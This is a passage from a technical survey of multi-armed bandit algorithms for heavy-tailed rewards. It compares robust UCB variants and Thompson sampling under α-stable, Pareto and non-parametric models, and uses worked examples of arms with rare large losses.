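Without a known bound, no algorithm can guarantee logarithmic regret, so the need for one is not a flaw of Robust UCB. Suppose an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem with bounded rewards, whatever the bounds are. Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues (2020) prove in *Bandit algorithms* that its regret divided by log T then tends to infinity on every problem that has an inferior arm. The same holds for the class of all sub-Gaussian rewards, all sub-exponential rewards, and all rewards with some finite moment of order above 1.

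The proof starts with an inferior arm whose rewards never exceed v and changes it so that, with a small probability γ, it pays an amount drawn uniformly between v and some larger number v′. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original arm to the changed one is −log(1 − γ) however large v′ is, and a large enough v′ makes the changed arm the best one.

It takes on the order of a million pulls to distinguish an arm that always pays 0 from an arm with mean 1 that pays up to 2 million with probability one in a million. Because the probability of the large payoff can be arbitrarily small, the smallest divergence to a better arm, KL_inf, is zero. The minimum number of pulls then exceeds every fixed multiple of log T.

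A hidden loss doesn't have this effect, because it can only make an inferior arm worse. If rewards have a known maximum, v′ cannot exceed it and the proof fails, even if losses are unbounded.

Ashutosh and colleagues also give an algorithm, R-UCB-G, that needs neither ε nor u. In round t it truncates rewards at f(t), where f grows more slowly than any power of t. For large enough T, its regret is about 32 f(T) log T for each inferior arm. The designer can make this growth as close to logarithmic as they like by choosing an f that grows slowly enough.

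How long "eventually" takes depends on the unknown moments. With f(t) = (log t)², one of the functions Ashutosh and colleagues use in their simulations, the threshold reaches 1,000 only in round 5 × 10^13. Until then, the algorithm counts every loss from the risky arm as zero. For this arm, the condition the theorem relies on holds only from about round 10^52. They suggest building a rough guess about the moments into f, which shortens the wait if the guess is good. Their simulations use only Gaussian arms, so they do not test the algorithm on rare large losses.

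Lee and colleagues also remove u from the estimator, by modifying Catoni's function so that the designer chooses a scale c instead. They then add random noise to each arm's estimate, much as Thompson sampling does. The moment bound u still appears in the guarantee. With ε = 1, the bound on the probability of a given error contains the factor exp(u/(2c²)), which is about 10^217 for the risky arm when c = 1, so choosing a suitable c requires a rough idea of u.

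### Adapting to unknown moments

Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues (2023) prove in *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* that no algorithm can match the known-moment regret rates unless it is given ε and u or some other assumption holds. If u could take either of two values, the algorithm's regret on at least one problem exceeds the known-moment rate by a factor that grows with the ratio of the two values. With finite variance, this factor grows like the fourth root of the ratio, so if the two values differ by a factor of 10,000, regret is about 10 times the known-moment rate, up to a constant. Not knowing ε increases regret by a factor of at least order T^(1/16).

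They then recover the known-moment rates under an assumption called truncated non-positivity, which they adapt from earlier work by Huang and colleagues. It says that the best arm's reward satisfies

E[X·1{|X| > M}] ≤ 0 for every M ≥ 0.

The left side is the truncation bias derived above. If it is never positive, truncation can raise the best arm's expected estimate but cannot lower it. This suits a best arm whose heavy tail lies on the loss side. UCB works as long as it does not underrate the best arm, so the learner no longer needs a moment bound to cover discarded gains. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the best arm's mean is at most its truncated mean plus

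√(2V log(1/δ)/n) + 10M log(1/δ)/n,

where V is the sample variance of the truncated rewards. The learner can compute all of this without knowing ε or u.

Setting M = 0 in the assumption shows that the best arm's mean must be at most zero, so a heavy loss tail alone is not enough. Whether the assumption holds also depends on where the designer places zero on the reward scale. The insurer who earns at most 3 and averages 1 violates it. Subtracting 3 from every reward fixes this, because no reward is then positive. Any designer who knows the largest possible gain can subtract it in the same way, although the shift may increase u.

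Under this assumption their algorithm, AdaR-UCB, has regret of at most

Σ_i [(120 (u/Δ_i)^(1/ε) + 24Δ_i/P_i(X ≠ 0)) log(T/2) + 20Δ_i],

where P_i(X ≠ 0) is the probability that arm i gives a non-zero reward. Genalti and colleagues also show that the assumption does not improve the worst-case rate for a learner who knows ε and u. Heavy losses on the best arm therefore don't make learning any faster, but they do let the learner manage without knowing the moments.

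The assumption does not restrict the other arms, which can have any tail that satisfies the moment bound. Truncation can still make an inferior arm with rare losses look good. The regret bound covers this case, but it contains u, so the learner cannot calculate in advance how long the error may last.

The risky arm shows how long that can be. Subtract 2 from all rewards, so that the risky arm pays −1 or −1,002 and the safe arm pays −1.5. AdaR-UCB pulls arms in pairs and uses half of the rewards to set the threshold M, by solving

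Σ min(X², M²)/M² = 5.8 log(1/δ),

with δ = 1/τ³ in the τ-th pair. Every loss beyond M adds 1 to the sum, so M stays below 1,002 until this half of the data contains about 17 ln τ losses. That takes about 430,000 pulls of the risky arm and 430 losses in total. Until then each loss enters the average as 0, which is better than any reward the arm can actually give.

### The price without extra assumptions

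*Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti and Metelli, 2026) derives what a learner can achieve assuming only a finite moment. The table gives the exponent of T in the worst-case regret. The last column is for an algorithm tuned to do as well as possible when ε = 1.

| ε | ε and u known | Only ε known | Neither known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
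| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Algorithms that don't know u also face a proven trade-off between hard and easy problems. With finite variance, if worst-case regret grows like T^d and regret on each fixed problem grows like T^c, then c + 2d must be at least 2. An algorithm with worst-case regret of T^(2/3) therefore has a rate of at least T^(2/3) on easy problems too, and lowering the easy-problem rate to T^0.4 raises the worst-case rate to at least T^0.8. If ε is unknown and can be arbitrarily close to zero, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret uniformly over all possible values of ε.

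The algorithm that achieves these rates pulls the arms in turn for a fixed number of rounds, computes each arm's median of means, and then commits to the arm with the highest one for all remaining rounds. With two arms and a million rounds, it pulls each arm about 6,600 times and splits the rewards into 338 blocks of 19. If the arms are the risky one and the safe one, hardly any blocks contain a loss, so the risky arm's median is 1 and the algorithm pulls it for the remaining 987,000 rounds. This is consistent with the theorem, whose bound is proportional to √u and omits logarithmic factors. Blocks long enough to reveal the losses would require a horizon of about 400 million rounds.

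Genalti and Metelli leave open which assumption is the weakest that restores the known-moment rates. Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, answer this with a condition on the best arm that they call visibility. Choose any set of rewards to leave out, with total probability p no larger than a limit q. Let b be E[(X − μ)·1{X left out}], the amount by which leaving these rewards out lowers the mean. Let v be the variance of the remaining rewards multiplied by their probability, 1 − p. Visibility with finite variance requires

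b ≤ a√(pv)

for every such choice and some constant a. After about 1/p pulls, the left-out rewards have typically not appeared yet, and the average of the others has a standard error of about √(pv). The condition therefore says that unseen rewards can add at most about a standard errors to the mean.

Leaving out rare losses makes b negative, so losses cannot violate the condition. If the arm that pays 1 or −1,000 is the best available, it satisfies visibility with a = 0. Its mirror image, which pays −1 with probability 0.999 and 1,000 otherwise, fails for every a, because the rewards the learner usually sees don't vary and don't indicate that a large gain is possible.

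Do and Nguyen prove that visibility is necessary and sufficient, up to constants, for achieving the known-moment rates. Their algorithm VT-UCB achieves these rates when it is given a and q. Suppose an algorithm achieves them whenever the best arm's reward is constant. Then for each best-arm distribution that falls too far outside the condition, there is a problem with that best arm on which the algorithm's regret grows like a power of T. A version of the condition that uses raw moments covers truncated non-positivity, symmetric rewards and shifted Pareto rewards. But the learner still has to know a and q, because no algorithm has logarithmic regret on every problem with a visible best arm. Neither a nor q depends on the units of the rewards, which may make them easier to guess than u.

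As with truncated non-positivity, the condition does not restrict inferior arms. VT-UCB discards the 24 ln T rewards furthest from each arm's initial median, which is 332 rewards when T is a million. On the risky arm, it discards the first 332 losses, so it keeps ranking that arm above the safe one for about 332,000 pulls.

In *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood*, Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal (2026) accept slightly more than logarithmic regret so that their algorithm, EL-F, needs no information about the scale or tails of the rewards. EL-F pulls the least-used arm whenever that arm has fewer than g(t) pulls, where g grows a little faster than log t. In other rounds, it reweights each arm's observed rewards to find the highest mean still compatible with them, and pulls the arm for which this mean is largest. The mean never exceeds the largest reward seen from the arm, so only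 the forced pulls protect against overlooking an arm whose large gains have not yet appeared.

For sub-exponential rewards, Gupta and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most g(T)·Σ_i Δ_i plus a constant that depends on the problem. For rewards with only a finite mean, they prove that R(T)/g(T) converges to Σ_i Δ_i with probability one. This second result doesn't bound expected regret at any given T, because a run can perform badly for a very long time before the ratio approaches its limit.

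Forced pulls help a good arm recover from early bad luck. With g(t) = (log t)², forced pulls alone bring the earlier good arm that lost 50 on its tenth pull to 103 pulls by about round 24,000. If it has not had a second loss, its average is then above the rival's 0.5. UCB with an assumed variance of 1 would take far longer to return to the arm. Thompson sampling has no schedule of forced pulls unless the designer adds one.

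## Thompson sampling with a heavy-tailed reward model

A learner can model rewards as heavy-tailed instead of truncating them, so that its posterior allows for extreme values. If the model and the prior are right, Thompson sampling has nearly the same regret guarantee as Robust UCB without computing a truncated mean.

### Borrowing another algorithm's confidence bounds

Thompson sampling pulls each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best. Therefore, given the history so far, the arm A_t that the learner pulls in round t has the same distribution as the best arm A*.

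Russo and Van Roy build their regret analysis on this fact. Let U_t(i) be any number that an analyst can compute for arm i from the history. If arm 1 has a 70% posterior chance of being the best, U_t(A*) equals U_t(1) with probability 0.7, and so does U_t(A_t). The two have the same expected value, so adding one and subtracting the other changes nothing:

E[μ(A*) − μ(A_t)] = E[U_t(A_t) − μ(A_t)] + E[μ(A*) − U_t(A*)].

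Summing over the rounds gives the Bayesian regret. Let U_t be an upper confidence bound. The first term is at most the width of the confidence interval for the arm the learner pulled, and that width shrinks as the learner pulls the arm more often. The second term is positive only when the bound fails, which is rare.

UCB has a similar decomposition, but its regret depends on the confidence bounds it uses. Thompson sampling never uses U_t, so the analyst can choose whichever valid bounds give the smallest regret bound. For rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy set U_t to each arm's average reward plus a margin and obtain a Bayesian regret of at most 2K + 4√(KT(2 + 6 log T)).

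For heavy-tailed rewards, the analysis can use Robust UCB's confidence bounds instead. Their margin after n pulls is proportional to u^(1/(1+ε)) ((log T)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)). Summed over N pulls of one arm, these margins are proportional to N^(1/(1+ε)). The total over all K arms is largest when the learner pulls them equally often, when it grows as K^(ε/(1+ε)) T^(1/(1+ε)), ignoring logarithms. The resulting bound on Bayesian regret grows at the same rate as Robust UCB's worst-case bound. The moment bound also keeps every mean between −u^(1/(1+ε)) and u^(1/(1+ε)), so the rare failures of the confidence bounds add only a term that doesn't grow with T.

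The algorithm doesn't take u as an input, but the prior has to contain the same information, because the argument works only if every reward distribution the prior allows satisfies the moment bound with the same u.

### What a correct prior says about unseen losses

A_t and A* have the same distribution only if the learner samples from the true posterior. This requires a prior that matches the distribution the problems are drawn from, a correct reward model, and exact sampling.

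Suppose, for example, that 90% of arms of a certain kind always pay 1, while the other 10% are like the risky arm and lose 1,000 with probability 0.001. The learner must choose between one of these arms and an arm known to pay 0.5. With the correct prior, it pulls the uncertain arm with probability 0.9 in the first round. After 693 pulls without a loss, the probability that the arm is risky has only fallen from 10% to 5.3%.

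The Bayesian regret is then at most about 100, however long the run. Half of this bound comes from arms with a hidden loss, which the learner pulls 1,000 times on average before a loss exposes them. The other half comes from rounds in which the learner avoids a harmless arm. This regret guarantee is excellent, but in a long enough run the learner still loses 1,000 once on every arm that hides a loss.

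The 10% figure has to come from outside the run, for instance from records of similar arms. If the prior rules out rewards of −1,000, the first such loss has probability zero under every hypothesis, and Bayes' rule gives no posterior.

### Thompson sampling for α-stable rewards

The best-known heavy-tailed version of the algorithm assumes α-stable rewards. As with Gaussians, the sum of independent α-stable variables with the same α is also α-stable. Each distribution has a location μ, a scale σ, a skewness β between −1 and 1, and an index α that sets how heavy the tails are. At α = 2 the distribution is Gaussian. For α between 1 and 2, the mean is μ, the variance is infinite, and the moment of order 1+ε is finite only if ε is below α − 1.

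These distributions generally have no simple formula for their density, which makes Bayesian updating difficult. Dubey and Pentland (2019), in *Thompson Sampling on Symmetric α-Stable Bandits*, get around this for β = 0. They assume that the learner knows α and σ and has to learn only each arm's mean. They then write a reward as a Gaussian whose variance is itself random:

r ~ N(μ, λσ²), where λ has a positive stable distribution with index α/2.

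This is a scale mixture of normals. Most rewards have a moderate latent scale λ, and an extreme reward usually has a very large one. If the learner knew every λ, the posterior for the mean would be Gaussian. With a Gaussian prior centred on μ₀ with variance σ², it would have

mean (μ₀ + Σ r_i/λ_i) / (1 + Σ 1/λ_i) and variance σ² / (1 + Σ 1/λ_i).

Each reward thus has weight 1/λ. The learner doesn't observe λ, so it has to draw λ too. Dubey and Pentland's algorithm, α-Thompson sampling, repeats these steps.

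1. Draw a mean for each arm from its current Gaussian and pull the arm with the largest draw.
2. Draw a latent scale λ for the new reward, given the current draw of the arm's mean.
3. Redraw the arm's mean, given that λ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times (50 in the experiments), then store the last λ and its effect on the arm's Gaussian.

Alternating between two unknowns in this way is called Gibbs sampling. Step 2 also requires rejection sampling, because the distribution of λ given a reward has no convenient form. The algorithm proposes a λ from its stable distribution and accepts it with probability proportional to the likelihood of the reward given that λ. Extreme rewards are likely only when λ is unusually large, so the algorithm rejects most proposals for them. At α = 1.3, a reward 1,000 scale units from the mean requires on the order of 8,000 proposals for each accepted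 one.

For a reward at a large distance v from the mean, the expected weight is about (α+1)σ²/v². Multiplying the weight by the distance gives (α+1)σ²/v, so a more extreme reward moves the estimate less. For example, the good arm returned nine rewards of 1 and then −50. With α = 1.3 and σ = 1, and ignoring the prior, this unlucky loss lowers the estimated mean by less than 0.01, whereas it lowers the ordinary average by 5.1. The learner with the stable model therefore keeps pulling the arm.

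Ignoring extreme rewards is reasonable when rewards are symmetric, because large gains and large losses cancel out on average. The risky arm has no large gains to offset its losses. The same model gives each loss of 1,000 a weight of about two in a million, so its estimate of the mean settles at almost exactly 1. Thompson sampling with this model therefore permanently favors the risky arm over the rival at 0.5, even after a thousand losses. Gaussian Thompson sampling with an assumed variance of 1 usually switches to the rival after the first loss.

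### The regret bounds and the sampler they assume

Dubey and Pentland bound the Bayesian regret of α-Thompson sampling by a constant times K^(1/(1+ε)) T^((1+ε)/(1+2ε)), for any ε below α − 1. The constant grows without limit as ε approaches α − 1. They also propose a robust variant that uses a truncated mean and has a bound of order (KT)^(1/(1+ε)), up to logarithmic factors. The table gives the limiting exponents, and its last row shows the rate derived above for exact posterior sampling.

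| Algorithm | α = 1.3 | α = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| α-Thompson sampling | K^0.77 T^0.81 | K^0.56 T^0.69 |
| Robust variant | K^0.77 T^0.77 | K^0.56 T^0.56 |
| Exact posterior sampling | K^0.23 T^0.77 | K^0.44 T^0.56 |

The robust variant's bound has the best possible exponent of T for a class defined only by a moment bound, but its exponent of K is optimal only at α = 2. With 50 arms and α = 1.3, the factor that depends on K is about 20 in the robust bound and 2.5 in the last row of the table.

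The worse exponent of T in the first row comes from the proof, which uses confidence bounds around the ordinary average, and heavy tails make those bounds wide. But α-Thompson sampling doesn't rank arms by their ordinary averages, and the decomposition works with any valid bounds, including those built from truncated means. An exact version of the original algorithm would therefore have the better rate without any truncation.

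Dubey and Pentland's algorithm, however, only approximates a full Gibbs sampler, which would redraw every latent scale whenever the estimate of the mean changed. It redraws only the latest scale and freezes the rest, so an early reward that looked like an outlier against a poor prior guess keeps its low weight even after later rewards show that it was typical. Dubey and Pentland chose this shortcut for speed. They acknowledge that it makes the posterior converge more slowly, but report that it works well in practice, and suggest redrawing a window of recent scales as an alternative.

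The robust variant departs further from the posterior of the stable model, because it no longer samples from that posterior if it uses the truncated mean to choose an arm. It is unclear from the printed pseudocode whether the truncated mean affects the choice. Each round ends by recomputing that mean, but the next draw uses quantities that this step doesn't change.

Dubey and Pentland's outlines of both proofs apply Russo and Van Roy's decomposition directly, without a term for these departures. Suppose that in each round the probability the algorithm gives to any set of arms differs from the exact posterior's by at most d. Replacing U_t(A*) with U_t(A_t) then introduces an error of up to d times the range of the means. If the means lie between 0 and 2,000 and d = 0.01, this error can add as much as 20 to the regret each round, so the total extra regret can grow linearly with T. A complete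 proof would have to show that d shrinks quickly enough.

A smaller mismatch is that the theorems assume every mean lies between −M and M, while the algorithm's Gaussian prior allows any real value.

### Simulations with symmetric rewards

Dubey and Pentland tested both algorithms on 50 arms over 5,000 rounds, with 100 runs each for α = 1.3 and α = 1.8. They drew the arms' means at random between 0 and 2,000 and set the scale σ to 2,500, so the noise was large compared with the gaps between means. The baselines were Gaussian Thompson sampling, Robust UCB with a truncated mean, and an ε-greedy algorithm, which pulls a random arm with a probability that declines over time and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far.

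Both new algorithms had lower regret than all three baselines. The robust variant converged faster than the original, especially at α = 1.3, where outliers are more extreme. Robust UCB did worse because its weak assumptions require it to explore for a long time. Gaussian Thompson sampling was competitive but often settled on the wrong arm when there were many arms.

The experiments provide some evidence that the algorithms tolerate an imperfect prior. Each arm's prior was a wide Gaussian around a randomly chosen centre, which did not match how the true means were generated. In a separate test with ten arms and 15,000 rounds, regret was lower when the prior centres were closer to the true means.

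These results are not evidence of how the algorithms handle rare large losses on an arm that otherwise looks good. Every reward came from the symmetric stable family that the algorithms assume, so extreme gains were as likely as extreme losses on each arm.

### Skewed stable rewards

The mixture cannot represent a skewed reward because each Gaussian in it is symmetric about the same mean. *Thompson Sampling on Asymmetric α-Stable Bandits* (Shi, Kuruoglu and Wei, 2022) extends the method to skewed rewards, motivated partly by negative skew in financial data. Of the stable models, this one comes closest to representing arms with heavy losses.

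A different auxiliary variable y for each reward replaces the latent scale. The joint density of the reward and y has an explicit formula even when β is not zero, so the learner can again alternate between drawing the auxiliary variables and drawing the mean. The mean no longer has a Gaussian distribution given those variables, and each update is slower than in the symmetric algorithm.

Modelling the skew could matter a great deal. If α = 1.3 and β = −1, the most extreme negative skew, about 77% of rewards are above the mean. A symmetric model places the mean among the typical rewards and so overestimates it. A learner given the true β can allow for the rare losses before any occur.

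Shi and colleagues state the same regret bound as Dubey and Pentland's first theorem, but their printed proof ends before deriving any regret. It only defines an upper confidence bound and the event that this bound holds. The claimed rate is still plausible for an exact sampler with a correct prior, since the regret decomposition requires only a moment bound and does not depend on skew.

The theorem also assumes that all arms have the same α, β and σ. A symmetric model would then overrate every arm by the same amount in the long run and still rank them correctly. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the dangerous case that matters most here, a choice between an arm with rare large losses and an arm without them.

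The learner also needs values for α, β and σ. Shi and colleagues estimate them from initial data and then treat them as known. If the initial data contain no large losses, the estimate of β won't reflect such losses, and later updates won't correct it because they change only the mean.

Their synthetic experiment used 30 arms, α = 1.3, σ = 500 and 2,000 rounds, and they report that the skewed model outperformed the symmetric one. They also ran tests on stock returns from 2016 to 2020 and on delays in loading the home pages of 760 universities. They report that UCB did relatively well on the delays, so the skewed model was not better in every case.

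### Pareto and Weibull rewards

Stronger theorems exist for simpler heavy-tailed families. Korda, Kaufmann and Munos (2013), in *Thompson Sampling for 1-Dimensional Exponential Family Bandits*, consider rewards whose density has the form

p(x | θ) = A(x) exp(T(x)θ − F(θ)),

with one unknown parameter θ per arm. Here T(x) is a function of the reward rather than the number of rounds. They prove that Thompson sampling with the Jeffreys prior attains the exact Lai–Robbins constant. This guarantee is frequentist, so the prior doesn't have to describe how problems arise, but the reward family still has to be right.

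One of their examples is the Pareto distribution with a known minimum m, in which a reward exceeds x with probability (m/x)^λ. The tail index λ is unknown, and the variance is infinite if λ is 2 or less. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/λ. After n rewards, it gives a Gamma posterior for λ with shape n and rate Σ log(x_i/m). (Their list of posteriors prints the shape as n + 1, which would follow from a flat prior.)

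The heavy tail does no harm because the learner estimates λ from the logarithms of the rewards, and log(x/m) has an exponential distribution, which is light-tailed. A reward a million times the minimum adds only 13.8 to the sum of these logarithms. The learner then calculates the mean as mλ/(λ − 1).

Suppose m = 1 and two arms have tail indices of 1.5 and 2, so their means are 3 and 2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the worse arm to the better one is about 0.038, so the learner needs about 27 ln T pulls of the worse arm. Robust UCB's regret guarantee for the same pair is about 223,000 ln T, even with the most favourable ε. That guarantee is an upper bound, so the real difference may be smaller, but knowing the shape of the tail clearly reduces the number of observations needed by a large amount.

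Korda and colleagues also cover Weibull rewards with a known shape k, which exceed x with probability exp(−(λx)^k). For k below 1, the tail is heavier than exponential, but every moment is finite. The learner records x^k instead of x, which again has an exponential distribution.

The prior must be chosen more carefully when the minimum of a Pareto arm is also unknown. *Optimality of Thompson Sampling with Noninformative Priors for Pareto Bandits* studies priors proportional to λ^(−k)/m, where k is an integer the designer chooses. A larger k puts more weight on heavy tails, so the learner more often draws a high mean for an arm that currently looks poor.

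| Prior | k | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 0 | At least of order √T on some problems |
| Reference | 1 | Logarithmic lower bound above the optimum on some problems |
| More weight on heavy tails | 2 or more | Best possible logarithmic growth |

The first two priors fail for much the same reason as the corresponding priors for Gaussian arms. If the best arm's first rewards happen to be close together, the posterior favors a thin tail. For example, if the arm returns 1.00 and 1.01, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its tail index λ is 201. Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance of drawing a tail index below 2 is then about one in 5,000, so the algorithm may not choose the arm again for a long time.

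The remedy is to cap the estimate of λ at n, the number of rewards from the arm, before drawing from the posterior. In the example, the cap is 2, and the chance of drawing an index below 2 rises to 59%. With this change, both the Jeffreys and the reference priors achieve the best possible logarithmic growth. The cap applies to a parameter, so the learner discards no large rewards. As in Dubey and Pentland's robust variant, the learner no longer samples from the exact posterior, but this proof analyses the modified algorithm directly instead of using Russo and Van Roy's decomposition.

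When the arms share a minimum, not knowing it does not change the leading constant. The paper's closed formula gives the same divergence, 0.038, for the pair of arms above.

### Turning the heavy tail towards losses

Pareto and Weibull rewards cannot fall below their minimum, so all of these examples have heavy tails of gains, not losses.

Korda and colleagues' theorem seems to cover one model with heavy losses that they don't discuss, because their general definition doesn't require rewards to be bounded below. Suppose an insurer collects a premium of 4 and pays a Pareto claim with minimum 1 and tail index λ. The reward x is 4 minus the claim, and its density λ(4 − x)^(−λ−1) has the required form, with T(x) = −log(4 − x) and θ = λ + 1. If the model allows only tail indices above 1, every mean is finite and rises with θ, as the theorem requires. Thompson sampling with the Jeffreys prior should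 then have the best possible logarithmic regret, even when the losses have infinite variance.

Suppose the insurer chooses between two types of policy, whose claims have tail indices of 1.5 and 2 and whose mean rewards are 1 and 2. Over T rounds, the insurer must sell the worse type at least about 22 ln T times, or about 300 times in a million rounds. The learner can estimate the tail index λ from ordinary claims, without waiting for a catastrophic one, and then use the Pareto formula to calculate how often a claim will exceed 1,000.

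This solution requires the learner to know the premium, the minimum claim and the shape of the tail. Changing the sign of the rewards isn't enough to extend the two-parameter theorem to losses. With gains, drawing a tail index of 1 or less implies an infinite mean, so the learner pulls the arm. With losses, it implies a mean of minus infinity, so the learner avoids the arm and collects no data that could correct the draw.

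The shape assumption also fails on the risky arm. Suppose a designer models that arm's reward as 2 minus a Pareto claim with minimum 1. The actual claims are 1 with probability 0.999 and 1,002 with probability 0.001. The average logarithm of a claim approaches 0.0069, so the learner settles on a tail index of about 145 and a mean reward of 0.993. The true mean is −0.001. More data make the learner more certain of the wrong value, because the logarithm reduces a claim of 1,002 to 6.9 and a Pareto distribution cannot represent a gap between 1 and 1,002.

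## Thompson sampling without a parametric reward model

A learner can avoid the Pareto model's mistake on the risky arm by assuming no particular shape for the reward distribution and using the observed rewards directly. Riou and Honda introduced a version of Thompson sampling that does this for rewards between 0 and 1 in *Bandit Algorithms Based on Thompson Sampling for Bounded Reward Distributions* (2020).

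### Random weights on the observed rewards

To use non-parametric Thompson sampling, the learner needs to know only the largest possible reward, x_max. After n rewards X_1, …, X_n from an arm, the learner takes three steps.

1. Add one artificial reward equal to x_max.
2. Draw n + 1 random weights that sum to 1 from the Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, which makes every such set of weights equally likely.
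3. Use the weighted average w_1X_1 + … + w_nX_n + w_{n+1}x_max as the arm's draw.

The learner then pulls the arm with the highest draw, as usual.

The good arm returned nine rewards of 1 and then −50, x_max is 1, and a rival arm has a known reward of 0.5. The good arm's draw depends only on the weight w given to the loss, because all the other values equal 1. The draw is 1 − 51w, which exceeds 0.5 if w is below 0.0098. Since w has a Beta(1, 10) distribution, the probability that the draw exceeds 0.5 is 1 − (1 − 0.0098)^10, or about 0.09. With Gaussian Thompson sampling and an assumed variance of 1, the probability was 3 × 10^−48.

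The learner therefore returns to the arm after about 11 rounds on average. If no second loss occurs, it picks the rival in a total of about 245 rounds, which adds about 110 to the regret. The Gaussian learner would add 0.449 to its regret in every remaining round.

The method recovers because a tiny weight on one reward is not very unlikely. The chance that w falls below a small number q shrinks only in proportion to q, at about 10q. But replacing the reward of −50 with −1,000,000 lowers the chance of choosing the arm to about five in a million, whereas the same change barely affected the learner with a Student t posterior.

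The artificial reward keeps the algorithm from abandoning an arm that has produced no good rewards yet. If the first pull returns −50, any weighted average of the observed rewards is −50 until the arm is pulled again. With the artificial reward included, the draw exceeds 0.5 in about 1% of rounds. EL-F, an algorithm by Gupta and colleagues, uses only observed rewards and relies on forced pulls to keep trying such arms.

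None of this helps with a loss that has not happened yet. On the risky arm that pays 1 or −1,000, every reward before the first loss equals x_max, so every draw is exactly 1 and the learner never picks the safe arm. After 693 rewards of 1 and one loss, it still picks the risky arm with probability 0.29 in the next round.

Non-parametric Thompson sampling is optimistic because it in effect adds one imaginary reward of 1 to the observed data, but no imaginary loss. In the earlier two-payoff model, a uniform prior on the loss probability in effect adds one of each. After k losses in n pulls, that prior gives a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) posterior, while non-parametric Thompson sampling gives the losses a total weight with a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. Riou and Honda say their method is not posterior sampling in the strict sense.

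### The smallest number of pulls without a model

Riou and Honda prove that the method is asymptotically optimal, meaning that its regret matches the best possible leading term as T grows. Without a parametric model, that term depends on the quantity KL_inf. For an arm with distribution F and a target mean μ,

KL_inf(F, μ) = inf {KL(F, G) : G in the allowed class, mean of G above μ}.

It measures how closely a distribution with a mean above μ can imitate the arm. Baudry and colleagues restate a 1996 theorem by Burnetas and Katehakis that extends the Lai–Robbins bound to general classes. Under the same condition on the algorithm as in that bound, the learner must, for large T, pull inferior arm k at least about

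ln T / KL_inf(F_k, μ*)

times in expectation.

For rewards with a known maximum, KL_inf has a formula with a single unknown:

KL_inf(F, μ) = max over ν between 0 and 1/(x_max − μ) of E[ln(1 − (X − μ)ν)].

For the risky arm and a safe arm at 0.5, the maximum is about 0.00019, at ν ≈ 0.001. The closest better distribution keeps the same two payoffs, so the minimum is again about 5,200 ln T pulls to leading order, the same as for a learner that knows both payoffs in advance.

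Gaussian Thompson sampling with an assumed variance of 1 usually makes far fewer pulls, but it stops pulling good arms after an early loss, so the lower bound does not apply to it. The leading term is informative only for long runs, because it exceeds the total number of rounds until T reaches about 56,000.

### When the largest possible loss is unknown

A designer may know the largest possible reward but not the largest possible loss. Honda and Takemura (2015), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of a New Bandit Algorithm for Semi-Bounded Rewards*, give the example of network routing, where the reward is the negative of the delay. A time limit bounds the rewards, but engineers usually set it far above normal delays.

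That caution weakens the guarantee for an algorithm that uses only averages and the range of the rewards. One such algorithm, kl-UCB, rescales rewards to between 0 and 1 and treats them as if they were coin flips. If the designer allows for losses of up to 1,000,000 when the risky arm can lose only 1,000, the leading term for kl-UCB rises from about 5,200 ln T pulls to about 5.2 million ln T. The bound for Bernoulli Thompson sampling uses the same divergence and rises by the same factor.

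Honda and Takemura prove that for rewards with a known maximum, KL_inf is the same whether or not the class of distributions has a lower limit. If a better distribution G includes losses beyond the limit, moving their probability up to the limit raises G's mean and makes G no easier to distinguish from the arm's actual distribution. Allowing larger losses therefore gives the learner no new way to be wrong about an arm that looks inferior.

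The proofs for non-parametric Thompson sampling by Riou and Honda and by Baudry and colleagues assume that rewards have a lower limit, which they set at zero. The algorithm never uses that limit, and adding a constant to every reward and to x_max adds the same constant to every draw, so the choices stay the same. The theorem therefore holds for any finite lower limit, even if the designer does not know it, but it does not cover losses that have no finite limit.

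Honda and Takemura do cover such losses, with an algorithm called IMED (Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence). IMED is deterministic. In each round it pulls the arm with the smallest value of

N_i · KL_inf(F̂_i, μ̂*) + ln N_i,

where N_i is the number of pulls so far, F̂_i is the distribution of the arm's observed rewards and μ̂* is the highest observed average. After the early loss of 50, the good arm's index is 10 × 0.146 + ln 10, or about 3.8. IMED returns to it once the rival has 44 pulls.

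The theorem requires E[exp(λX)] to be finite for all λ in some interval around zero, for at least one best arm. Because rewards have a maximum, this only requires that arm's probability of a loss above x to fall at least exponentially in x. IMED then attains the optimal leading term without needing the rate of decay as an input.

Inferior arms need only a finite mean, so their losses can follow a power law. The guarantee therefore covers a choice between a steady arm and one with rare large losses that follow a power law, as long as the steady arm is better. Large losses on an inferior arm enter KL_inf through a logarithm and only make the arm easier to reject. If every arm meets the exponential condition, the regret beyond the leading term stays bounded as T grows.

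The best arm needs the stricter condition because its early rewards may be unusually low. If its first n rewards have a KL_inf of u from a mean slightly below the true one, IMED may pull other arms for about n·exp(nu) rounds before returning to it. Honda and Takemura show that the probability of such a start falls like exp(−λnu) with λ above 1, so the expected number of rounds lost this way is finite. That step needs little more than a finite mean. They use the exponential condition to control how far the arm's ordinary average falls below its mean, and conjecture that a condition on moments would be enough.

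In simulations with five arms and exponentially distributed delays, IMED had close to the lowest regret of the algorithms that were not given the shape of the distribution. Honda and Takemura also compared two versions of KL-UCB, a UCB algorithm built on KL_inf, and found that using the exponential shape made only a modest difference.

### When randomized algorithms achieve logarithmic regret

Baudry and colleagues explain why Thompson sampling and related algorithms succeed on so many classes of rewards. Let p_k be the probability that the algorithm pulls arm k in the next round, given the history, and let n be the arm's number of pulls so far. Apart from a small correction to the exponent, they require

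p_k ≤ C_n exp(−n D(F̂_k, μ̂*)) and p_k ≥ (p_j / c_n) exp(−n D(F̂_k, μ̂*)) for every other arm j.

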